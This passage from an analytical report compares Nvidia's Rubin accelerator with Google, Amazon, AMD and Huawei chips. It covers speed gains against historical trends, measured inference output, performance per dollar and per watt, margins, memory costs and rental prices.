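The table uses GB200 as the baseline where possible, and GB300 where the tests used that instead. Where it lists two expected gains, the first is based on the general trend and the second on Nvidia's own trend. The expected gains for delivered output are based on trends in peak speed, which are only a stand-in for trends in delivered output.

| Measure | Baseline | Observed gain | Expected gain | Verdict |
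|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 and FP8 speed | GB200 | 3.5 | 1.7 / 2.5 | Above both trends |
| Dense BF16 speed | GB200 | 1.6 | 1.7 / 2.5 | Just below the general trend, far below Nvidia's own |
| Memory bandwidth | GB200 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Above |
| Transistors | GB200 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Below Moore's law |
| FP8 speed per watt, at the reported 2,300 watts | GB200 | 1.8 | 1.8 | On trend |
| Training speed, MLPerf average | GB300 | 1.55 | 1.4 / 1.7 | Above the general trend, below Nvidia's own |
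| Output per package, up to 100 tokens per second per user | GB200 | 2.9 | 1.7 / 2.5 | Above both trends |
| Output per megawatt, up to 100 tokens per second per user | GB300 | 2 | 1.4 | Above |
| Output per megawatt, near 200 tokens per second per user | GB300 | 4 | 1.4 | Far above |
| Tokens per dollar of TCO, up to 100 tokens per second per user | GB200 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Below |
| Tokens per dollar of TCO, at 200 to 250 tokens per second per user | GB200 | 3 | 1.8 | Above |

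## Do chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei show the same jump?

Rubin beat the general trend by a factor of two in FP8 and fell slightly short of it in BF16. If rival chips show the same pattern, the causes probably include industry-wide changes such as multi-die packages, higher power limits and shorter number formats.

The table applies the same test to four other makers. It uses only the 2.3-year doubling time, because the 1.32-year figure describes Nvidia's flagships.

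| Step | First shipments | Years | Format | Observed gain | Expected gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5p to v7 | Q4 2023, Q3 2025 | 1.75 | BF16 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Google TPU v6e to v7 | Q3 2024, Q3 2025 | 1.0 | BF16 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Google TPU v7 to 8i | Q3 2025, Q3 2026 | 1.0 | FP8 | 1.1 or 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 or 1.6 |
| Google TPU v7 to 8t | Q3 2025, Q4 2026 (assumed) | 1.25 | FP8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
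| Amazon Trainium2 to Trainium3 | Q4 2024, Q4 2025 | 1.0 | BF16 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Amazon Trainium2 to Trainium3 | Q4 2024, Q4 2025 | 1.0 | FP8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| AMD MI300X to MI355X | Q1 2024, Q3 2025 | 1.5 | FP16 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| AMD MI355X to MI455X | Q3 2025, Q4 2026 (assumed) | 1.25 | FP4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B to 910C | By Q1 2024, Q1 2025 | At least 1 | 16-bit | 2.2 | At least 1.4 | At most 1.6 |

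Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's quarterly shipment estimates. Its records for AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so the MI300X and 910B may have shipped earlier, which would lower their ratios. The 910C's date is the quarter when its estimated sales jumped from 12,500 to 150,000. Amazon's dates are when it opened each chip to cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Huawei volumes combine outside analysts' estimates, while the TPU volumes come from a financial model of Broadcom, which develops and supplies TPUs with Google. Any of these dates could be off by a quarter or more.

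Each of the four makers has at least one ratio above 1, so the recent pace is not unique to Nvidia. AMD's 1.2 for the MI355X equals Blackwell's ratio over Hopper, but the larger ratios need more explanation.

### Google's two product lines

Google has often sold two kinds of TPU, an "e" series built for efficiency and a "p" series built for training large models, according to StorageReview. The v6e, also called Trillium, doubled the v5p's 16-bit speed but had a third of its memory and 41% less memory bandwidth. The v7, called Ironwood, is a large chip again, so its gain over the v6e reflects both a generation of progress and a move up the product range. *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*, in The Next Platform, calls the v6e a fair baseline for inference but the v5p a better one for training.

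Ironwood's BF16 speed is 2,307 TFLOP/s, up from 459 for the v5p, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. That fivefold gain over 21 months is three times the gain expected from the general trend and twice that expected from Nvidia's own trend.

Most of the TPU gain comes from larger matrix units. A TPU multiplies matrices in a square grid of multiply-accumulate cells, with the weights held in place while the other inputs flow through. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that the grid grew from 128×128 cells in the v5 generation to 256×256 in the v6e and Ironwood. That raises each grid's work per clock cycle from 16,384 to 65,536 multiply-accumulates, a factor of four. The remaining factor of 1.26 must come from a faster clock or more grids.

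Google Cloud advertised a larger jump, promising ten times the v5p's peak performance. That figure compares Ironwood in FP8 with a chip that has no FP8 circuits, and Google's specification table lists the v5p at 459 TFLOP/s in both FP8 and BF16. But the v5p could process 8-bit integers at 918 trillion operations a second, so the gain at 8 bits is fivefold, the same as in BF16. The analyst site xpu.pub instead attributes the tenfold figure to a factor of four from larger grids and another factor of four from FP8, partly offset by a slower clock. That explanation can't be right, because Ironwood is only twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16.

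Google was also catching up. Its v5p shipped a year after the H100 and had 46% of its 16-bit speed, while Ironwood shipped nine months after the B200 and had 103% of its speed. Google's own chips improved three times as much as the trend predicted. But Ironwood is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, which shipped two and three-quarter years earlier, and that is almost exactly the gain predicted by a doubling every 2.3 years.

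Ironwood is faster than the v6e mostly because it has two TensorCores, one on each compute die, while the v6e has one. TensorCore is Google's name for a whole processing core, which is much bigger than Nvidia's tensor cores. Each core became only 1.26 times as fast, slightly less than the 1.35 times expected over a year. Epoch AI lists the v6e at 380 watts and Ironwood at 960, so power rose in proportion to speed.

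### The eighth generation

For its eighth generation, Google designed separate chips for training (8t) and inference (8i). According to ServeTheHome's report from the 2026 Hot Chips conference, it did this because circuits that a workload leaves idle still take up area and part of the power budget.

Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, list the 8t at 12,600 TFLOP/s in FP4, a format that Ironwood lacks. They say that FP4 doubles the matrix units' throughput, which implies about 6,300 TFLOP/s in FP8, or 1.37 times Ironwood's speed. Google's claim of nearly three times the computing power per pod, its largest cluster of directly linked TPUs, then breaks down as

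1.04 × 1.37 × 2 = 2.85

for slightly more chips, faster chips and the switch from FP8 to FP4. Memory bandwidth fell by 11.5%. If the 8t ships by the end of 2026, it will be just below the general trend.

The 8i is harder to judge because its FP8 speed is unclear. Gupta and Mugazambi list its peak as 10,100 TFLOP/s in FP4. i-SCOOP reports 11.6 exaflops (11.6 million TFLOP/s) in FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips, which is also about 10,100 TFLOP/s per chip, though FP8 uses twice as many bits per number. The 8i is 2.2 times as fast as Ironwood in FP8 if it runs FP8 at the same rate as FP4, but only 1.1 times as fast if it runs FP8 at half that rate.

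Much of what Google changed in the 8i does not show up in its peak speed. Ironwood's chips sit in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so a message crossing 1,024 chips arranged 8×8×16 may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i's new layout needs at most seven. Fewer hops matter for models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, which may sit on any chip in the system. The 8i also has three times Ironwood's on-chip memory.

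Broadcom began production shipments of the 8i in the quarter ending in early August 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as calling the chip at least comparable to Vera Rubin. Chip for chip, Rubin has 3.5 times the dense FP4 speed and more than twice the memory bandwidth, so the specifications don't support his claim. A planned 8i Max would double the 8i's speed and bandwidth. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed every eighth-generation system as "coming soon".

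### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon lists Trainium2 at 667 dense TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,299 in FP8, and Trainium3 at 671 and 2,517. Trainium3 is nearly twice as fast in FP8 but barely faster in BF16. Rubin also improved much more at 8 bits than at 16. Dense figures matter here because both Trainium chips have circuits for sparsity, which TPUs lack, as StorageReview notes.

The FP8 ratio depends heavily on the dates used. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon was already receiving 125,000 Trainium2 chips a quarter in early 2024, long before outside customers could rent them. Measuring from then would lower the ratio from 1.4 to about 1.1.

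Both Trainium chips are also far slower than contemporary chips from Nvidia, Google and AMD. Amazon links many of them together, so a data centre's performance can rise substantially even when each chip improves only a little. NAND Research contrasts Amazon's use of one design for both training and inference with Google's separate chips for each.

### AMD, and the comparison with Nvidia

AMD's MI355X runs at about 2,500 TFLOP/s in FP16, compared with 1,300 for the MI300X. The MI325X, which came between them, added memory but no arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the MI355X, AMD's first chip with FP4, at 10,066 TFLOP/s in that format and the MI300X at 2,615 in FP8. Comparing those two figures across formats would give a gain of 3.8 times, double the 1.9 times in FP16. Power rose by almost the same factor as FP16 speed, from 750 watts to 1,400.

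Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best data-centre GPU from Nvidia, AMD and Intel in each year from 2017 to 2025. In 2017 Nvidia's V100 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's best chip in FP16, because it had tensor cores and AMD's chip had nothing similar. AMD added its own matrix circuits in 2020 and had passed Nvidia by 2025, when the MI355X was 1.12 times as fast as the B300. Intel's Max 1550 roughly matched the H100 in 2023, but its 2024 chip, a more general-purpose design, fell far behind. The comparison includes no Intel chip for 2025.

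| MI355X against B300, 2025 | Leader | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | AMD | 1.12 |
| FP32 speed | Nvidia | 7.15 |
| FP64 speed | AMD | 62.9 |
| Dense FP4 speed | Nvidia | 1.3 |
| Power limit | AMD higher | 1.27 |

AMD's FP64 lead mostly reflects Nvidia's decision to remove FP64 circuits from the B300. Its FP16 lead depends on which Nvidia chip is compared. The comparison used the server version of the B300, but the faster rack version almost equals the MI355X. Nvidia also left 16-bit speed unchanged in 2025, when AMD launched a new generation, and Rubin's BF16 speed is 1.6 times the MI355X's.

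In eight years, AMD's best chip went from 5.1 times slower than Nvidia's to 1.12 times faster, which means its speed grew by 5.7 times as large a factor. That overstates the difference in underlying pace, because AMD's one-time gain from matrix circuits came during this period and Nvidia's came before it. The better reading is that the makers have converged, since the B200, Ironwood and MI355X shipped within a year of one another and their 16-bit speeds are within 12% of each other.

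Tracking the fastest chip from any maker avoids counting catch-up as progress:

| Fastest chip in 16-bit arithmetic | First shipments | Gain over H100 | Expected gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Q4 2024 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| MI355X | Q3 2025 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Rubin | Q3 2026 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

By this measure, the industry has been 10 to 30% ahead of the general trend since the H100, a much smaller excess than most of the makers' own jumps suggest.

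Tom's Hardware lists AMD's MI455X at 40,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, four times the MI355X and slightly above Rubin's 35,000, with 432 gigabytes of memory. If the FP4 figure is for dense computation and AMD ships the chip in quantity by the end of 2026, its gain over the MI355X will be 2.7 times the trend, compared with 2.1 times for Rubin over GB200.

Comparing single packages will also become less informative. AMD's earlier chips go into servers of eight, but the company designed the MI455X for a rack called Helios, which links 72. Nvidia made the same change with Blackwell. A large model spread across nine times as many closely linked chips can run much faster, a gain that per-package figures don't show. AMD now has to get the links and software working at that scale.

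### Huawei without the newest factories

US export controls deny Huawei access to the most advanced manufacturing, so its chips are a rough test of what design can achieve without it. The 910B and 910C both use 7-nanometre processes, nominally the same class as Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 910B is equivalent to about 0.35 H100s and its 910C to 0.77. But the 910C combines two dies of the 910B's type in one package, and its power limit is 700 watts instead of 400. The gain per die is about 10%, far below trend. Each 910C die delivers roughly 380 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with 312 for the single die in Nvidia's A100, which shipped almost five years earlier.

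The Huawei comparison is only a partial control. Nvidia doubled its speed per transistor between the A100 and the H100, which suggests that better design could have got more out of an older process than Huawei did. Huawei also has less access to advanced memory because export controls generally cover high-bandwidth memory newer than the HBM2 standard, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. The comparison does show that a maker can double the speed of a package without a new process by doubling the silicon, as Nvidia did with Blackwell.

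Huawei applies the same approach to whole systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910C packages to provide about 290,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 1.6 times as much as a rack of 72 GB200s. It uses more than five times as many packages, and their combined power limit is about three times as high.

Huawei's next step looks modest too. Its September 2025 roadmap lists the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, at 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 2,000 in FP4. The 910C already performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, so the planned chip would be slower at 8 bits and faster only in FP4.

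### Measured output

Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google has not submitted TPUs to MLPerf's inference tests in 2026. The first outside measurements of Ironwood came in September, when Ibarra, Quilici and Shan ran Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, in FP8 on Ironwood, B200 and B300. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

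At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood processed 9,364 input and output tokens per second per chip, compared with 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300. That 5% lead fits Ironwood's specifications, which list a peak FP8 speed 3% higher than Blackwell's. The two Nvidia chips nearly tied, which also confirms that the B300 added no FP8 speed. But users waited longer for Ironwood's first token, an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 for the B200 and 2.4 for the B300. At most higher speeds per user, the Nvidia chips processed more tokens per chip, and Ironwood led only after the analysts adjusted for its lower cost.

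The test favoured Ironwood in two ways. Google had spent hundreds of engineering hours tuning this model, and the analysts ran Nvidia's chips in FP8, although they run faster in FP4 with some loss of quality. But Google's software for outside customers still lacked two important techniques, which favoured Nvidia. In one, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. The other processes prompts on separate chips from those that write the answers.

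Results on other models may be worse, because a large grid is efficient only when the model's matrices fill it. Attention in many models works on blocks 128 numbers wide, which fill half of a 256-wide grid and limit those multiplications to 50% of peak speed. Blocks 64 wide limit them to 25%. Nvidia's chips work on smaller tiles and lose much less. Models designed for GPUs therefore get only part of the fourfold gain from Google's larger grids.

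AMD's chips show a wider gap between specification and output. The MI355X has slightly higher peak FP4 speed than the B200, equal memory bandwidth and more memory. But at 100 tokens per second per user, the MI355X produced 57 output tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 117 for the B200 and 193 for the B300, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* (July 2026 snapshot).

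Software probably explains much of this. In an earlier FP8 test, SemiAnalysis found that the MI355X was competitive with the B200 for its cost when both ran the open-source program SGLang, but fell behind when the B200 used Nvidia's own software. AMD has done better in MLPerf. The Decoder reports that the MI355X closed the gap there for single servers in 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that AMD's progress in peak speed is too small to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's software libraries remain ahead.

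The MI455X has not yet had a comparable test. SemiAnalysis' list of benchmarked chips did not include it in August 2026, so the figure for its fourfold gain comes from AMD's specifications.

### What companies are buying

Sales have shifted towards the newer and larger chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom's TPU shipments had risen about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Dividing one increase by the other gives

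2 ÷ 1.65 = 1.21

so the average chip became about 21% more powerful in three months. The larger part of the increase came simply from shipping more chips.

Over a full year, by contrast, the growth in computing power came almost entirely from more powerful chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for the third quarter of 2025 total about 781,000 TPUs, nearly all of them v6e chips, with the computing power of 796,000 H100s. A year later the number of chips was almost the same, but their computing power was 2.5 times as high. The average TPU rose from about 1.0 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. This is slightly above Ironwood's 2.3, which suggests that the total already included the first 8i chips.

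This comparison is approximate because Epoch AI keeps revising its model. One revision in its *Changelog* raised the estimated computing power of TPUs by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only 5%. The jump in Google's chips also comes partly from a return to bigger chips after the v6e, which Google cannot repeat every year.

Buyers are also moving towards custom chips. According to a forecast in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), shipments of these chips will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Google owned more AI computing power than any other company, most of it in TPUs.

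Huawei's share is much smaller. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that its production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

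## Do buyers get the gain per dollar and per watt?

Companies buy chips with limited budgets and run them on limited electricity, so the speed of a single package is only part of what matters to them. The gain in performance per dollar from one generation to the next is

gain per dollar = gain in speed ÷ rise in price

and putting power in place of price gives the gain per watt. If a new chip is 2.5 times as fast and costs 2.5 times as much, its buyer gets more computing in each package but pays the same for each operation.

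Del Sozzo and colleagues note that as GPUs have improved, they have generally become more expensive and used more energy, unlike ordinary processors in the late twentieth century. By their figures, Nvidia's B300 costs almost five times as much as the top server processors of 2025 and uses two to three times as much power.

### Performance per dollar of all chips sold

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The study covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. It measures performance in TPP and adjusts prices for inflation. For each quarter Q, it divides the total TPP of the chips sold by the total spent on them:

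perf/$(Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q))

Suppose buyers purchase 100 H100s at $28,000 each and 50 GB200s at $37,000 each. Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and each GB200 about 40,000. Buyers therefore get about 3.58 million TPP for $4.65 million, or 0.77 TPP per dollar, compared with 0.57 for the H100 alone and 1.08 for the GB200 alone. The average is closer to the H100's figure because buyers spent 60% of the money on H100s.

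Performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, and then average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The averages and shares below come from the study's quarterly table, which sets the H100 at its 2025 price to 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
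|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when Blackwell already had most of the market, the average rose by only about 2%.

Because growth was so uneven, the result depends a lot on where the period starts and ends. The older trend for price-performance, a doubling every 2.1 years or 39% growth a year, lies inside the study's interval. It also predicts the 2.5-fold rise that occurred between the first and last quarters. The fitted rate is higher because the average dipped in 2023 and then climbed steeply. The study therefore does not show that price-performance growth has clearly sped up.

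Export controls also affected the curve. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for China, gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and took about a tenth of spending in early 2025. By the end of the year, the H20 was no longer in the table, which raised average performance per dollar without any chip improving.

### Hopper raised prices, and Blackwell gave more of the gain to buyers

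The study's figures allow a direct comparison of Nvidia's last two changes of generation before Rubin. At a doubling time of 2.1 years, the expected gains are

2^(2.5 ÷ 2.1) = 2.28 and 2^(2 ÷ 2.1) = 1.94

| Step | Years | Gain in speed | Rise in price | Gain per dollar | Expected gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, at early 2023 prices | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 0.56 |
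| H100 to GB200, at late 2024 prices | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 0.99 |

The H100 was the larger jump in engineering terms, but Nvidia charged about $30,000 for it, compared with $12,000 for the A100. After two and a half years, buyers got 1.27 times the performance per dollar, not the expected 2.28 times. Adjusting the A100's price for inflation since its launch would raise the gain somewhat, but not to 2.28 times.

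The GB200's gain per dollar matched the trend. The gain looks slightly better when measured against the H100's original price. In constant dollars, the GB200 gave 2.15 times the performance per dollar of an H100 bought in early 2023.

Blackwell did not make up for Hopper's poor value. From the A100 to the GB200, speed rose eightfold and price threefold. Speed per dollar therefore rose by a factor of 2.6 in four and a half years, compared with the factor of 4.4 predicted by the long-run trend.

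GB300 scores 2.33 in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 1.76 for GB200, but only because its TPP is based on its FP4 speed. Its FP8 speed is the same as GB200's, and its price is higher. Dividing the score by 1.5, its gain in FP4 speed over GB200, leaves 1.55, so a buyer who used GB300 for 8-bit or 16-bit work got about 12% less performance per dollar than with GB200.

Counting GB300's FP4 (4-bit) speed affects the headline result because the chip accounted for more than half of all spending in that quarter. Refitting the study's quarterly figures using only GB300's 8-bit speed lowers price-performance growth from 49% a year to about 40%, almost exactly the older trend. The apparent acceleration therefore comes mostly from one chip's FP4 circuits.

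### What the study leaves out

The study uses peak speeds, so it misses gains from memory, links and software. It also counts chips when makers sell them, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

It gives every chip except the H100 a single price for the whole period, so it would not show a discount to a large customer or a price rise in 2026. GB200's score still rises from 1.72 to 1.76 because inflation lowers the real value of an unchanged price. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline trends, still gave the 49% figure in November 2026, but the underlying series ends before Rubin and the 2026 price rises.

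The way the study prices Google's and Amazon's chips matters more for comparing makers. Neither company sold its chips to outsiders during the period, so the study uses what each paid its manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices also include its profit, so TPUs and Trainium chips look much cheaper by comparison than they would be for an outside buyer.

But it does not explain the growth. For the Nvidia chips that the study lists separately, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold between the first and last quarters, slightly more than for all chips combined.

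Epoch AI's chip sales data lists each chip's price or procurement cost, power and 8-bit speed. The table's last three columns are scaled so that the H100 equals 1, using the study's 2025 price for that chip.

| Chip | Price or cost | Power (watts) | 8-bit speed | Speed per dollar | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 | 700 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
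| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,000 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v5p | $6,400 | 540 | 0.46 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,300 | 380 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Google TPU v7 | $13,000 | 960 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 500 | 0.67 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
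| Huawei Ascend 910B | $15,000 | 400 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 700 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Some of the jumps in speed among Nvidia's rivals disappear when measured per dollar. AMD's MI355X is 1.9 times as fast as the MI300X but costs 2.2 times as much, so its buyers got about an eighth less speed per dollar. Google's TPU v7 is 2.5 times as fast as the v6e but costs three times as much. Compared with the v5p, the earlier large chip, the v7 offers 2.5 times the speed per dollar after 21 months, while the trend predicts 1.8 times. All these prices are estimates, and the AMD result in particular would change if large customers got big discounts.

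### Margins and the cost of memory

The silicon accounts for only a small part of an Nvidia chip's price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts Nvidia's gross margin on the chip, the share of the price left after production costs, at about 80%. High-bandwidth memory makes up $2,900 of the $6,400 production cost, advanced packaging $1,100, and the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, less than 15%. The estimate covers only the accelerator module, not the server.

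When margins are this high, a difference of a few points changes the price substantially. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85%. A chip that costs $6,400 to make would sell for about $42,700 at an 85% margin and $32,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's price of $37,000 for the Blackwell chip implies a margin of 83%. These estimates come from different analysts, but they suggest that part of Blackwell's better value came from Nvidia accepting a slightly lower margin.

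Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. This covers the whole company, including networking and complete racks, so it is lower than the margin on a chip. It shows no sign that competitors are forcing Nvidia to cut prices.

Memory is now pushing prices up. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies' share stayed at 13–14%. A better manufacturing process can therefore do little to lower a chip's cost directly, although it can make the chip faster.

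Memory prices then rose further. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that the investment firm Bernstein thinks HBM4, the memory Rubin uses, could cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, compared with about $15 for the B200's memory. At $53, Rubin's 288 gigabytes would cost about $15,300, more than twice the production cost of an entire B200.

Nvidia expects to absorb some of the higher cost of memory and pass on the rest. According to TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*, a Chinese report on Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call, the company forecast that more expensive memory would cut its gross margin to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. It expected higher prices and newer products to bring the margin back to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits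 $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that fiscal year.

If Nvidia's prices were unchanged, a fall in its margin from 74.8% to 71.5% means its costs rose from 25.2% of revenue to 28.5%, an increase of 13%. To keep its old margin, Nvidia would have to raise prices by 13%, which would reduce buyers' performance per dollar by about a tenth.

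### Rubin's price-performance

Nvidia does not publish a price for Rubin, but the bank Morgan Stanley has estimated one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives its figures as $55,000 per Rubin package and about $7.8 million per rack for the largest cloud companies. A GB300 rack costs about $4 million on the same estimate. (The article's own text puts the rise in memory costs at 435%, not the 485% in its headline.)

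The rack price rose faster than the chip price. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, reports increases of 57% for the GPUs and 233% for circuit boards. Each Vera Rubin rack also has 54 terabytes of memory for its Vera processors, compared with 17 in a GB200 rack, and at least $1 million of flash storage, compared with almost none in a GB200 rack. Memory of all kinds costs about $2 million per rack.

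Estimates for the older racks vary. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from the investment newsletter Data Gravity, examined recent purchase orders and found that GB300 racks cost just under $5 million, including about $3.4 million for the 72 GPU modules. The orders were small, and the largest buyers probably pay less. The article also cites about $3 million for a GB200 rack.

Dividing Rubin's gains in dense speed by each possible rise in price gives the following gains per dollar:

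| What the buyer compares | Rise in price | FP4 | FP8 | BF16 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, $55,000 against $37,000 for GB200 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Package, $55,000 against $43,000 for GB300 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rack, $7.8 million against $3 million for GB200 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Rack, $7.8 million against $4 million for GB300 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
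| Rack, $7.8 million against $5 million for GB300 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Adjusting for inflation would raise these gains by a few per cent. In FP8, Rubin beats the trend in every comparison except the one with the GB200 rack. In BF16, it falls short of the trend in every comparison, and in two of the rack comparisons a dollar buys less BF16 speed than before. Using Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million per rack would make every rack result about 14% worse.

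The package comparison overstates Rubin's gain per dollar. Morgan Stanley's subtotal counts the $2 million of memory separately from the GPUs, so the $55,000 figure may leave out some of the memory in the Rubin package. A buyer also cannot use the package without the rest of the rack. But the rack comparison slightly understates the gain, because GB200's buyers had to get storage separately. The FP8 gain over GB200 should lie between the rack's 1.3 times and the package's 2.4 times, and the trend's 1.8 times is near the middle of that range.

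So although Rubin's FP8 speed rose 3.5-fold, twice the increase expected from the general trend, its gain per dollar is probably close to ordinary. None of these figures is close to the fivefold gain in performance per dollar over GB200 that Ibarra and colleagues report for DeepSeek R1, or the tenfold cut in cost per token that Nvidia advertises. Those two gains are measured in delivered output, which depends on the model and on how fast each user receives the output.

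### Rents tell a different story from purchase prices

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour and have benefited less from falling costs. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put rents in late November 2026 at $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual H100 transactions at $2.74 an hour in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53.

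A B200 therefore rented for 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as an H100, although its dense FP8 and 16-bit speeds are only 2.3 times as high:

| B200's peak speed per rental dollar, relative to the H100 | H100 at $3.53 | H100 at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Same format (FP8 or 16-bit) | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| FP4 on the B200, FP8 on the H100 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Someone renting by the hour got more arithmetic per dollar from the old chip unless the work could run in FP4. The comparison is rough because the two rental prices are six weeks apart and come from different kinds of index. The B200's rent is also an implied price, which can move quickly. For example, the B300's premium over the B200 fell from about 27% to 14% in a week.

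Renters presumably pay the extra because Blackwell improves on Hopper in more than peak speed. It has more memory and can serve models that are too large for Hopper or run too slowly on it. But rental rates do not confirm that the price per operation has fallen for renters.

Owners seem to be keeping much of the gain. Data Gravity works out what a GB300 costs to own by spreading the $5.68 million cost of an installed rack over five years and adding about $318,000 a year for space and power. A rack has 630,720 GPU-hours in a year. If customers use 80% of them, each hour costs

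($1,136,000 + $318,000) ÷ 505,000 = $2.88

At 60% use the cost rises to $3.84, still little more than a third of the November rent. Customers on long contracts pay well below the listed hourly prices, so the typical gap is smaller, but a gap this wide suggests that demand exceeds supply.

The H100's rental price also suggests a shortage. At $2.74 an hour, renting out one chip continuously brings in about $24,000 a year, close to its 2025 purchase price of $26,000. If anyone could buy a GB200, with nearly twice the performance per dollar, few people would pay that much to rent a chip that first shipped in 2022. Companies that can get new chips therefore benefit from the falling purchase cost that Epoch AI reports, while others pay prices set by scarcity.

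### Performance per watt

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GB300 rack drawing 140 kilowatts uses about $123,000 of electricity a year, about a ninth of the rack's annualized purchase and installation cost. Data Gravity concludes that keeping the chips busy matters much more to profits than the price of electricity.

Performance per watt matters because a data centre often cannot get more power soon enough or at a reasonable price. When its power supply is fixed, it can add computing only by using more efficient chips.

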